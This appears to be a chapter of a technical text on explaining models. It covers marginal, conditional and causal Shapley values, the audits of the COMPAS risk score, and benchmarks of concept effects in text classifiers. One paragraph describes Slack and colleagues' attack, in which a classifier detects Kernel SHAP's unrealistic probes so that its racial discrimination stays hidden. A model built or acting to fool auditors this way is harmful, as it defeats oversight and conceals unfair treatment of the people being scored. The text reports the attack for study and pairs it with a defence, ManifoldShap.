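The value of x₁ is 1/4 in the conditional version and 1/2 in the marginal version. The conditional version gives equal credit to x₁, which the network uses, and x₂, which it ignores. This is consistent with the rule that an input which adds nothing gets zero, because the rule applies to v, and knowing x₂ changes the conditional v even though changing x₂ never changes f.

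The same thing happens to the first lender, whose score is 2x₁ + 3x₂, where income and savings have averages of 0 and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that the average of each is 0.8 times the other. For an applicant one unit above average on both, the score is 5, and the marginal values are 2 for income and 3 for savings. In the conditional version, v(income) = 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 and v(savings) = 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, so the value of income is

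½ × 4.4 + ½ × (5 − 4.6) = 2.4

and that of savings is 2.6. The 4.4 is the slope that a regression gave when the file had no column for savings. Conditional Shapley values take this omitted-variable bias and average it into the explanation.

### The marginal version as backdoor adjustment

Janzing and colleagues justify the marginal version with a causal graph in which a hidden cause makes three inputs correlated and all three affect the output. As with the lenders' networks, the other inputs satisfy the backdoor criterion, so the adjustment formula gives

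E[y | do(x₁)] = Σ f(x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(x₂, x₃)

This is v(1) in the marginal version. Replacing P(x₂, x₃) with P(x₂, x₃ | x₁) gives the conditional version, E[y | x₁]. The 2019 objection to regression therefore applies to Kernel SHAP with conditional averages but not to Kernel SHAP as Lundberg and Lee built it.

The formula draws x₂ and x₃ together, so they stay correlated with each other and lose only their correlation with x₁. Some programs draw each missing input separately, as LIME does for tabular data, which produces even stranger combinations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts nevertheless rated this variant the clearest.

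Janzing and colleagues answer the objection that inputs often affect one another by separating an object's true features from the values that somebody feeds to the algorithm. An applicant's actual income affects her actual savings, and both determine the numbers on her form, but those numbers do not affect each other. An intervention on the network changes only the numbers on the form, so explaining the output doesn't require a causal model of people's finances, only the knowledge that the inputs determine the output.

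People often call the result "interventional Shapley values". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses "marginal" instead, because "interventional" leaves unclear whether the intervention is on the model's input or on the real-world quantity that input represents.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear functions. They defined an input's correct contribution as its weight times its difference from its average. One simulation used three inputs, one with zero weight, and another used ten, three with zero weight. The inputs were Gaussian, and each of 1,000 runs used new random weights and correlations. For real data, they used 10,299 smartphone recordings of people's movements, each with 561 measurements. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four measurements at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained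 its output for a random recording.

The marginal version came closer to the correct contributions in these tests, and in the simulations it was most precise for the inputs with zero weights. The paper presents the errors as histograms, without averages. The marginal version was almost certain to do better, because the tests define the correct contribution as the weight times the distance from the average, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear function. Any error in the marginal version is therefore sampling noise. The tests are useful evidence that the versions differ noticeably on real measurements, but they can't show which version is better.

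### Inputs the network has never met

The usual complaint about the marginal version is that it runs the network on impossible cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a data set with two independent features, x₁ and x₂, and a third feature computed from them, x₃ = x₁x₂. To compute v when x₁ and x₂ are known, the marginal version draws x₃ from other rows, so x₃ almost never equals x₁x₂. The network was not trained on such cases, but its outputs on them affect the explanation.

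How much this matters can be worked out for two simple networks. One computes f = x₃, the other computes f = x₁x₂, and they agree on every possible row. Both x₁ and x₂ average zero. For the row (2, 3, 6), the output is 6 and the Shapley values are:

| Network | Marginal values of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Conditional values of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₃ | 0, 0, 6 | 1, 1, 4 |
| f = x₁x₂ | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 4 |

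The marginal values correctly show which columns each network uses. A programmer would want to know this, because an error in computing x₃ would corrupt one network's output but not the other's. But no test on real rows could distinguish the networks, and training may produce one rather than the other by chance. Someone who only wants to know how the outputs relate to real cases has reason to prefer an explanation that is the same for both.

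Because Kernel SHAP relies on impossible cases, a classifier can also be designed to hide discrimination from it. In an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020, the classifier checks whether a case looks realistic. It discriminates by race if the case does, and otherwise uses a harmless column. Most of the cases that Kernel SHAP makes up look unrealistic, so the explanation shows the harmless column.

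Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), two of whom had argued for the marginal version in 2019, proposed a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets the known inputs by intervention but discards any resulting case that falls outside a realistic region. They tested it on a simulated function that equals x₁ on realistic cases, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.85. The table shows how often each method wrongly ranked x₂ above x₁ in 500 cases, before and after they added a large multiple of x₂ to the function outside the realistic region.

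| Method | Original function | Altered outside the realistic region |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on all cases | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

Conditional values ranked x₂ first in over 30% of cases for the original function. Taufiq and colleagues then repeated Slack's attack on a data set about crime in US communities, with harmless columns correlated with race. Both marginal and conditional values ranked a harmless column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most communities and never ranked a harmless column first.

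The altered function does use x₂, but only on cases that hardly ever occur, so whether the marginal version is wrong about it depends on the question. The compromise also has a drawback, which Taufiq and colleagues describe as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy. In the Janzing example, ManifoldShap loses the marginal version's causal accuracy entirely. With x₂ set to 1, the only realistic case has x₁ = 1, so discarding the others gives v(x₂) = 1, and ManifoldShap returns the conditional values of 1/4 and 1/4. When overlap fails completely, no method can separate the effects of two inputs while using only realistic cases.

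### What an input reveals

Some users want to know what an input reveals about the output, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose an applicant to the first lender has average savings and an income one unit above average. Her marginal values are 2 for income and 0 for savings, while her conditional values are 3.2 and −1.2. Unlike the marginal values, the conditional values reflect that her savings are low for someone with her income. Her score is therefore lower than her income alone would suggest, so savings get a negative value.

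Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, where a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. If race is not an input, changing it cannot affect the output, but its conditional values can still be nonzero because race predicts the inputs that the network uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same with body mass index in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, its conditional values were not zero, although the model never received it. They note that plain correlations can also reveal such stand-ins.

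Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits some purposes, and they give one test that favours each version. The test favouring the marginal version used a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, in order, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the other. This is again nearly true by definition, because setting an input to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly the marginal value. The ranking is also unreliable as advice to applicants, who cannot change their incomes while everything else in their lives stays the same.

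An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the conditional version. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, fitted a Lasso and ranked the genes by average Shapley value. At every list length, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking. The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, including true causes, and the conditional version gives some credit back to the dropped genes. It also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect, so the ranking is a list of candidates to test by experiment. Marginal values recovered the true genes about as well when the Lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took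 six hours.

Conditional Shapley values also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input changes the conditional values of all the others. In the Janzing example, x₁ has a value of 1/2 on its own, 1/4 beside one copy and 1/6 beside two, although the network stays the same. Two auditors could therefore report different values for a sensitive attribute only because one of them included a column that duplicates it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes that nobody should use the conditional version when inputs are correlated, because it treats correlation as causation. That seems too strong for a user who is asking about correlation, but it is right about anyone who reads the values as causal effects.

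### Putting the world's causes back in

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept that v should come from interventions but reject the separation between true features and the values on the form. In their version, setting an input also changes whatever it causes in the world, as when a degree changed people's jobs in the pay example. The values then depend on why the inputs are correlated. For the Janzing example, where the network computes x₁, the values of x₁ and x₂ are:

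| Why the inputs are equal | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |

The conditional version gives x₂ credit in every row, even where x₂ is only a consequence of x₁, an error that *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) calls "causal reversion". The marginal version never gives x₂ credit, even where changing x₂ in the world would change the output. Only the causal version distinguishes the rows, and it needs the analyst to specify which row applies.

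Heskes and colleagues illustrate the point with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December. Both days had a temperature of about 13 degrees, which is cool for October and warm for December. The marginal values were much the same for the two days, with nearly all of the effect attributed to temperature. The causal values differed between the days because some of the effect was attributed to the season, which affects the weather. Heskes and colleagues think this is closer to how people explain things, but they leave testing whether users agree to later studies.

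The method does not need a complete causal graph. The analyst groups the inputs, orders the groups from causes to effects, and states whether correlations within each group come from a hidden cause or from mutual influence. In the bicycle example, the long-term trend came first, then the season, then the weather.

An alternative by Frye and colleagues counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁ in the Janzing example, x₂ gets the whole 1/2 and x₁, the only input the network reads, gets nothing. Heskes and colleagues show that this method can be fragile. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that x₁ comes first, the values change to 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, even though x₁ has no influence on x₂.

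*RelShap* (2026) applies a similar idea to tables in which one column is computed from another. For a linear model, it moves half of the derived column's marginal value to the source column. This matches the middle row of the table above, where half of the credit moves from x₁ to its cause.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes separately reporting how much of an input's conditional value comes from the network's use of that input and how much comes from the input's correlation with others. For the first lender's applicant with a score of 5, this kind of split would divide income's conditional value of 2.4 into 2 from the network's use of income and 0.4 from income's correlation with savings.

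### Separating kinds of relevance

In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) regards each version as suited to a different question. For Watson, an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned should use the marginal version, even if some of the made-up cases are unrealistic, such as teenage grandmothers. Someone planning an action in the world needs the causal version. Watson recommends the conditional version for questions about realistic cases when causal relationships are unknown or do not apply, as with the pixels of an image.

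*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) extends this approach beyond Shapley values by distinguishing several ways an input can be irrelevant. An input is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the network's output. It is statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome, either alone or once the other inputs are known. It is irrelevant to prediction if the best model without it predicts just as well, and causally irrelevant if setting it would not change the outcome.

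Suppose the outcome in the Janzing example also equals x₁. Then x₂ is informative alone but adds nothing once x₁ is known, so neither the network nor the best predictor has to use it. Whether x₂ is causally relevant depends on whether it affects x₁ in the world. Much of the argument over the 1/4 attributed to x₂ therefore disappears once people specify which kind of relevance they mean.

Raskutti and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a Shapley value of zero. In the causal version, an input whose setting never changes v gets zero, but an input with large effects can get zero too, because effects in different subsets can cancel. Consider a network with two independent yes-or-no inputs, each equal to 1 half of the time. It outputs 3 if both are 0, 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. The average output is 1, and knowing either input to be 1 lowers it to 0.5. For the case (1, 1),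 the value of x₁ is therefore

½ (0.5 − 1) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0

But switching x₁ from 1 to 0 in this case lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the average causal effect of x₁ over all cases is −1. Raskutti and colleagues do not suggest that such cancellation is common, but they know of no general condition that rules it out.

The opposite can also happen. In one of their simulations, three inputs formed a chain, each a noisy copy of the one before, and only the last determined the outcome. SAGE, a method that uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among its inputs, gave credit to the earlier inputs because they improve predictions when the last one is missing. This is a mistake if an analyst wants to know which columns to drop, but not if they want to know what an intervention would do, since changing an early input changes everything after it.

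In practice, the choice of software often determines which distribution is used. The *shapiq* (2024) package offers both versions but describes marginal sampling as the standard one, and it reports that no method of estimating the conditional distribution is clearly best. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), no method until recently gave reliable confidence intervals for conditional importances; the paper supplies them for importance across a whole population. Even a narrow interval would not make a conditional value a causal effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that whether Kernel SHAP is correct depends on the value function v that the user chose. Anyone who publishes SHAP values should therefore state how the program filled in the missing inputs and, for the causal version, what causal order the analyst assumed.

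## The COMPAS risk score: a regression on logged outputs

LIME and Kernel SHAP need to run the model on new inputs. Outsiders could not do this with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts and jails use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and had only a file of past defendants and their scores. COMPAS is not known to be a neural network and is probably a much simpler formula, but the same problems arise when explaining any closed model from such a file, because nobody randomised the inputs and some may be missing.

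### ProPublica's regression

In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* argued that the COMPAS score was biased against black defendants. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth.

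COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more means medium or high risk. For 6,172 people assessed before trial, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression that predicts the log-odds of a medium or high score from:

- race and sex
- the number of prior offences, and whether the current charge was a misdemeanour
- age in three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45
- whether the person committed a new offence within the next two years

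The coefficient for black defendants, compared with white ones, was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. It multiplies the odds of a higher score by e^0.477, or 1.61. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, but this figure applies only to the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. His predicted chance of a higher score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. For a similar man under 25 with three prior offences, the chances are 64% and 74%, so with the same coefficient, a black defendant is only 16% more likely to get a higher score.

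*Machine Bias* made a causal claim when it said that the test "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. But it also reports that race is not among the 137 questions from which Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, derives its scores. If so, changing a defendant's race while keeping all his answers the same would not change his score, and the coefficient of 0.477 must have another source. The aim sounds more modest in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, which describes it as identifying "a possible relationship between race and receiving a high score" while controlling for other variables.

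Controlling for later offences also makes the coefficient harder to interpret. ProPublica controlled for them to account for differences in reoffending rates, but an offence committed after the assessment cannot have influenced the score. The later offence may also be a collider. If unemployment and heavier policing of black residents both make a new arrest more likely, comparing only people who were arrested again creates an association between race and unemployment, just as two dice rolls become associated when their total is fixed.

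### How a wrong age curve can produce a race coefficient

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, repeated the regression on slightly different data and got a similar race coefficient of 0.521. They argue that the three age bands could have produced this coefficient.

Suppose a score depends only on age, giving 6 points to people aged 27 and 4 points to people aged 40. Both ages are in the middle band. In that band, 70% of black defendants are 27 and 30% are 40, while for white defendants the shares are reversed. The average scores are then

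black defendants: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4

white defendants: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6

A regression given only the age band treats all these people as the same age, so it cannot use age to explain why some score two points more than others. Black defendants in the band are younger on average, so race helps predict who has the higher score, and least squares gives it a coefficient of 0.8. If the regression had a separate column for each exact age, race's coefficient would be zero, because everyone aged 27 gets 6 points and everyone aged 40 gets 4.

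This is the same misspecification bias that made the office network seem to depend on complaints. Modeling the effect of age as a straight line could also cause it.

In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages are in ProPublica's middle band, so the problem is plausible. Its size depends on how steeply the COMPAS score falls with age.

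### Reconstructing the age curve

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violent-crime version of the score. It subtracts a multiple of the person's age and a multiple of their age at first arrest, then adds multiples of three subscales built from the questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues could compute only some of the questionnaire items:

| Subscale | Items available | Used in |
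|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General score |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent score |
| Vocational and educational problems | 0 of 12 | Both scores |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General score |

Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. The average would not isolate the age term, because people of different ages may also answer the many missing questions differently. According to the guide, only the two age variables can lower a score, so the lowest possible score at a given age belongs to someone with no earlier arrest and the minimum on every subscale. If the file contains such a person at most ages, the lowest scores show the effect of age, regardless of how everyone else answered.

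These lowest scores lie on a curve, whereas the published formula would put them on a straight line. The general score, before its conversion to the 1–10 scale, falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.033 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. The violent score falls by 0.205 a year up to age 22 and by 0.026 a year after 48.

Nobody outside the company could check whether these people really had the minimum on the missing subscales. But the curve is still good evidence against a straight line. It is smooth, and at many ages several people share exactly the same lowest score, as one would expect if they had reached a floor. It also stayed the same when Rudin and colleagues used at most 150 people of each age, so it does not simply result from the file containing more young people.

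It is weaker evidence about what remains of the score once the effect of age is removed. For people on the curve, age and age at first arrest are equal, so the curve combines the effects of both. Subtracting the curve from the score of a 40-year-old first arrested at 18 treats him as if he had first been arrested at 40.

### What happened to race

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age at first arrest, with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 for boosted decision trees. They conclude that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

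However, a variable can have a sizeable coefficient even if adding it improves accuracy only slightly. Adding race to the linear model lowered the average squared error by about 0.0125, from 0.328 to 0.316. If a yes-or-no variable splits the sample evenly and is unrelated to the other variables, adding it lowers the squared error by b²/4, where b is its coefficient. About half of ProPublica's sample was black, so b would be roughly 0.22, and larger if race is correlated with the other variables. On the reconstructed curve, two young defendants four years apart in age differ by 0.22. A gap of this size would matter to a defendant, although the errors alone do not show which group has the higher remainder.

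The 2018 preprint of Rudin, Wang and Coker's *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* concluded that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race" and mistakenly described ProPublica's age term as linear. The published version corrects the description and adds "other than through age and criminal history" to the conclusion. Both versions show that a formula without race can fit the scores almost as well as one with it. That is a good reason to reject ProPublica's coefficient as proof that COMPAS depends on race, but it does not prove that COMPAS is independent of race or of things closely related to race. Two formulas can fit the same data equally well and still respond differently to a changed input, as with the lender's network when every applicant with a clean record had a job.

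### Audits with a flexible age curve

The age bands are not the whole explanation, because race still has weight in a model with a flexible age curve. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) had already fitted such a model to the COMPAS scores in *Distill-and-Compare*. It adds up a separate curve for each variable, and it predicted higher scores for black defendants than for white ones.

The method works well when the file contains the inputs that the score uses. For a simple New York police-stop score that gives 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances of the stop, it recovered those points exactly and gave zero to every other variable. For a Chicago police score, the file had 16 variables, and the police said they used eight of them. The fitted curves were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex.

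Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs. They fitted one model to the scores and another to whether the defendants reoffended, using the same variables for both. If the data lack a variable that affects the score and also helps predict reoffending, both models should make larger errors for the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was about 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other scores they audited. The test cannot detect a missing input that affects the score but does not help predict reoffending.

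None of their models, including random forests, predicted COMPAS scores with a typical error below about 2 points on the 10-point scale. Training on just 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1, so better predictions required more variables about each person, and adding more people would probably not have helped much.

The omitted-variable formula shows how missing columns can bias the race coefficient. If being out of work raises the score, and black defendants with the same recorded history are more often out of work, the race coefficient includes part of the effect of unemployment. Improving the age curve cannot remove this bias. Rudin and colleagues make the same objection to both earlier analyses, but their own models of the remainder lack the same columns, so it limits their conclusions too.

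### Northpointe's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza call the formula in the guide "clearly informal" and say that discussing how to transform variables was beyond the guide's scope. They do not defend a linear age term here, and Rudin and colleagues take the reply as a sign that the score may indeed transform age. Rudin and colleagues also report that Northpointe describes COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables.

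Two of the company's other objections affect the reconstruction more. Rudin and colleagues tested whether the remainder still depended on age by fitting models with and without age, but both sets of models included age at first arrest. The two ages are closely related, so leaving one out may make little difference even if the remainder still depends on age. Rudin and colleagues answer that they found no clear dependence on age at first arrest.

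Jackson and Mendoza also point out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction counted charges. Rudin and colleagues found a clearer relationship between criminal history and the score when they switched to arrests. Their original finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore have come partly from poor data. This problem also affects the race comparison, because controlling for a badly measured variable removes only part of the difference due to that variable.

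The company also objects to the claim that COMPAS scores depend on 137 inputs. The *Official Response to Science Advances*, which Northpointe published under its newer trade name, equivant, says that most of the questions assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 inputs.

### An effect of race and a disparity by race

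A score that does not use race can still rate black defendants as riskier on average. Rudin and colleagues demonstrate this with a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Among people who were not arrested again, the rule wrongly flagged black defendants about 10% more often than white ones. The rule's only input is age, so the disparity arises entirely because the black defendants were younger.

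A disparity could arise through many other COMPAS inputs, including education and employment. Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy.

Whether to control for these inputs depends on the question. An analyst checking whether the program uses race should hold every input fixed. But if the question is whether black defendants with similar records get higher scores, the analyst should leave employment out, because controlling for it would hide any disparity that arises through employment. Controlling for prior offences can also hide part of a disparity, if police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct. Controlling for age does not cause this problem, because race does not affect how old a person is. An analyst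 who wants to set age differences aside needs to model age accurately.

For the question about similar records, ProPublica's regression was right to omit the variables it did, but it handled age too crudely. The audit by Tan and colleagues suggests that a racial gap remains when age is modeled with a better curve. Neither analysis shows that COMPAS uses race as an input, and *Machine Bias* should not have described the race coefficient as an isolated effect.

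### What access would settle the matter

A complete list of inputs would show whether the program reads race. Running the program a few dozen times with only the age changed would show how the score changes across the full age range, without a regression or assumptions about who is in the dataset.

To explain the disparity, an auditor would also need the defendants' actual answers. The auditor could then give everyone the same employment answers, run the program again and measure how much the gap between black and white defendants' scores shrinks. That reduction is an average causal effect on the output for the people the county assessed.

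Jackson and Mendoza say that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring process. If so, Broward County could have run these checks itself. Rudin and colleagues reply that the people being scored do not have this access, and they cite a Wisconsin case in which the court required reports to warn judges that Northpointe keeps the model's weights secret. They also mention that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

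Even with full access to the program, a black defendant could not learn from it alone what his score would have been if he had grown up white, with whatever difference that would have made to his schooling, work and contact with the police. Somebody would have to work out what the answers on his questionnaire would have been before the program could score them.

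## Concepts in text: regression checked against rewritten reviews and CVs

Explaining a text classifier often requires an input that does not exist, as with the COMPAS defendant who grew up differently. A concept is a human-level property, such as whether a reviewer liked the food. To measure its effect, someone has to write the review that the same diner would have written after a bad meal.

### Why concepts are harder than inputs

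Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f as

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

This is an average causal effect, but the intervention takes place before the text or image exists. The concept affects the text or image, which then determines the classifier's output. Anyone who can run the classifier can find exactly what output a given text or image produces, but the concept's effect on the text or image depends on how the world produces them.

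When an analyst measures the effect of a single input, holding all the other inputs fixed closes every backdoor path. But a concept affects the output only through the inputs, so holding them fixed also removes the concept's effect. The analyst has to control for other concepts instead, and Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the ones that matter.

Concepts also tend to occur together. Goyal and colleagues showed the consequences with a network that classified pictures of a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. They varied how often horizontal and vertical bars were red, and measured the true effect of colour by recolouring the bars.

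| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of red | Raw difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

If the two kinds of bar are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal. A network that uses only orientation will therefore predict "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars, which explains the first row. In the last row, the network did use colour, which was almost as good a guide as orientation during training, but the raw difference still overstates colour's effect by about 70%.

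Comparing red and green bars of the same orientation would remove this bias. The analyst knows to control for orientation and can record it without error. Reviews have many more properties, and the labels for these properties may be wrong or missing.

### Reviews with one thing changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) starts with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable and four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Paid crowdworkers edited the reviews so that one concept became positive, negative or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

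Two versions of a review that differ in one concept form a counterfactual pair. The difference between the classifier's outputs for them is the individual causal concept effect:

f(version with the new value) − f(version with the old value)

Abraham and colleagues judge explanations against this. They trained several classifiers to predict the star rating, using only one version of each review so that the classifiers could not learn from the pairs. The table shows the average effect, in stars, of changing a concept from negative to positive, for a classifier based on the language model BERT and for the human ratings.

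| Concept | Effect on BERT's rating | Effect on people's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the order of the concepts is the same in both. But service appears to shift BERT's ratings by over 0.4 stars more than it shifts human readers' ratings, so a restaurant owner who relied on BERT would overestimate how much better service would improve human ratings.

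The edited reviews are an imperfect standard of comparison, because editors sometimes change more than they should. One pair in the collection consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The editor of the second version only had to remove any opinion of the ambiance, but the rating went from one star to five. Such cases seem uncommon. The collection contains two edits for each of 176 combinations of a review and an editing goal, and the ratings of most of these pairs differ by at most one star.

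### CONEXP and S-Learner

Most analysts have no counterfactual pairs, only ordinary reviews, the classifier's outputs and perhaps some concept labels. Abraham and colleagues tested how well several methods could predict the individual effects from such data.

CONEXP, short for "conditional expectation", is the raw difference that gave the wrong answer for the coloured bars. It estimates the effect of good food as the average output for reviews that praise the food minus the average for reviews that criticise it.

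S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the labels of all four concepts. It then changes one label, holding the other three fixed, and measures how much the prediction changes. Like LIME, it fits a surrogate model, but it uses concepts instead of words as inputs and a logistic curve to keep probabilities between 0 and 1.

A small example shows what the extra labels can do. Suppose a classifier's rating is

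1 + 2 × food + 1 × service

where each concept is 1 if the review praises it and 0 otherwise. Half of the reviews praise the food. Of these, 80% also praise the service, compared with 20% of the rest. CONEXP then puts the effect of food at 2 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 = 2.6. A linear regression on both labels gives the correct answer, 2.

Suppose one service label in ten is wrong, at random. The formula for two inputs then gives food a coefficient of 2.28, so nearly half of the bias returns. Mislabelling is a concern in CEBaB, where S-Learner used labels predicted by another model. The models that Abraham and colleagues trained for this task scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

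BERT outputs five probabilities, one for each star rating, so an effect is a list of five changes. Abraham and colleagues compare the estimated list with the actual one using three measures, where lower is better. The L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared gaps, reflects errors in both size and direction. The cosine distance compares only direction, and is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. The norm difference compares only the overall size of the change.

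| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Matching to a similar review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

S-Learner did better than CONEXP on every measure, and the same was true for the three other networks that predicted ratings on a five-star scale. When the networks classified reviews only as good or bad, S-Learner estimated the size of the effects much better (0.30 against 0.50 for BERT), but CONEXP estimated their direction slightly better.

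This comparison can't establish that the controls gave S-Learner its lead, because S-Learner also had more information. It received predicted labels for the particular review it was explaining, whereas CONEXP received only the concept being changed and how it changed. Abraham and colleagues point to this difference in access when they explain the results.

Scoring each review separately also puts CONEXP at a disadvantage, because CONEXP gives the same estimate for every review. Suppose better food adds three stars to half of the reviews and one star to the other half. A method that correctly reports the average effect, two stars, is still off by one star on every review. CONEXP would therefore have errors of this sort even without confounding. A cleaner test would average S-Learner's estimates too, and compare both methods with the average effect over all the pairs. Abraham and colleagues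 define such a comparison in an appendix but did not run it.

### Matching to a real review

The last row of the table is for a simple baseline that Abraham and colleagues included. To estimate the effect of changing the food to good, it looks for a real review with good food and the same predicted labels for service, ambiance and noise. It then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the match. This controls for the same concepts as S-Learner without assuming that their effects follow any particular curve.

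Abraham and colleagues judge matching the best method overall. It did better than several more elaborate methods that need access to a network's internals, including TCAV, whose estimates of direction for BERT were no better than random. But its lead over S-Learner is small. For BERT, the three distances average 0.62 for matching and 0.64 for S-Learner, and S-Learner does better for two of the other three networks.

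A matched review differs from the original in its unlabelled features, such as length, style and the dishes it mentions. These differences add noise, which averaging over several matches reduces. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with BERT, and using ten matches instead of one lowered the L2 distance from 0.81 to 0.68.

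Gat and colleagues also had ChatGPT write the counterfactual review, using a prompt that names the concept to change and tells the model to keep the confounders fixed. Averaged over the three distances and five classifiers, the error was 0.30 with this method, compared with 0.58 for a single match on labels and 0.52 for the best of the matching methods, which they had trained for the purpose.

They argue that any faithful explanation must at least be order-faithful, meaning it should rank one concept's effect above another's only if the true effect is larger. They prove that any method that relies only on observed data can fail this test. The proof adds a hidden confounder that leaves the texts unchanged but reverses the order of two effects. According to the theorem, explanations based on approximate counterfactuals pass the test because the average output for those counterfactual texts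 equals the average under the intervention. Whether a language model's rewrites have this property in practice has to be tested, and CEBaB may make them look better than they are, because its "true" counterfactuals are also rewrites, by people instructed to change as little as possible.

### Texts from a known causal graph

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace the human editors with a simulated world whose causal structure they wrote. Each concept has an equation that computes its value from its causes and random noise. GPT-4o then turns the concept values into a text. To vary the texts, the researchers also give it a random persona and a random template based on real writing.

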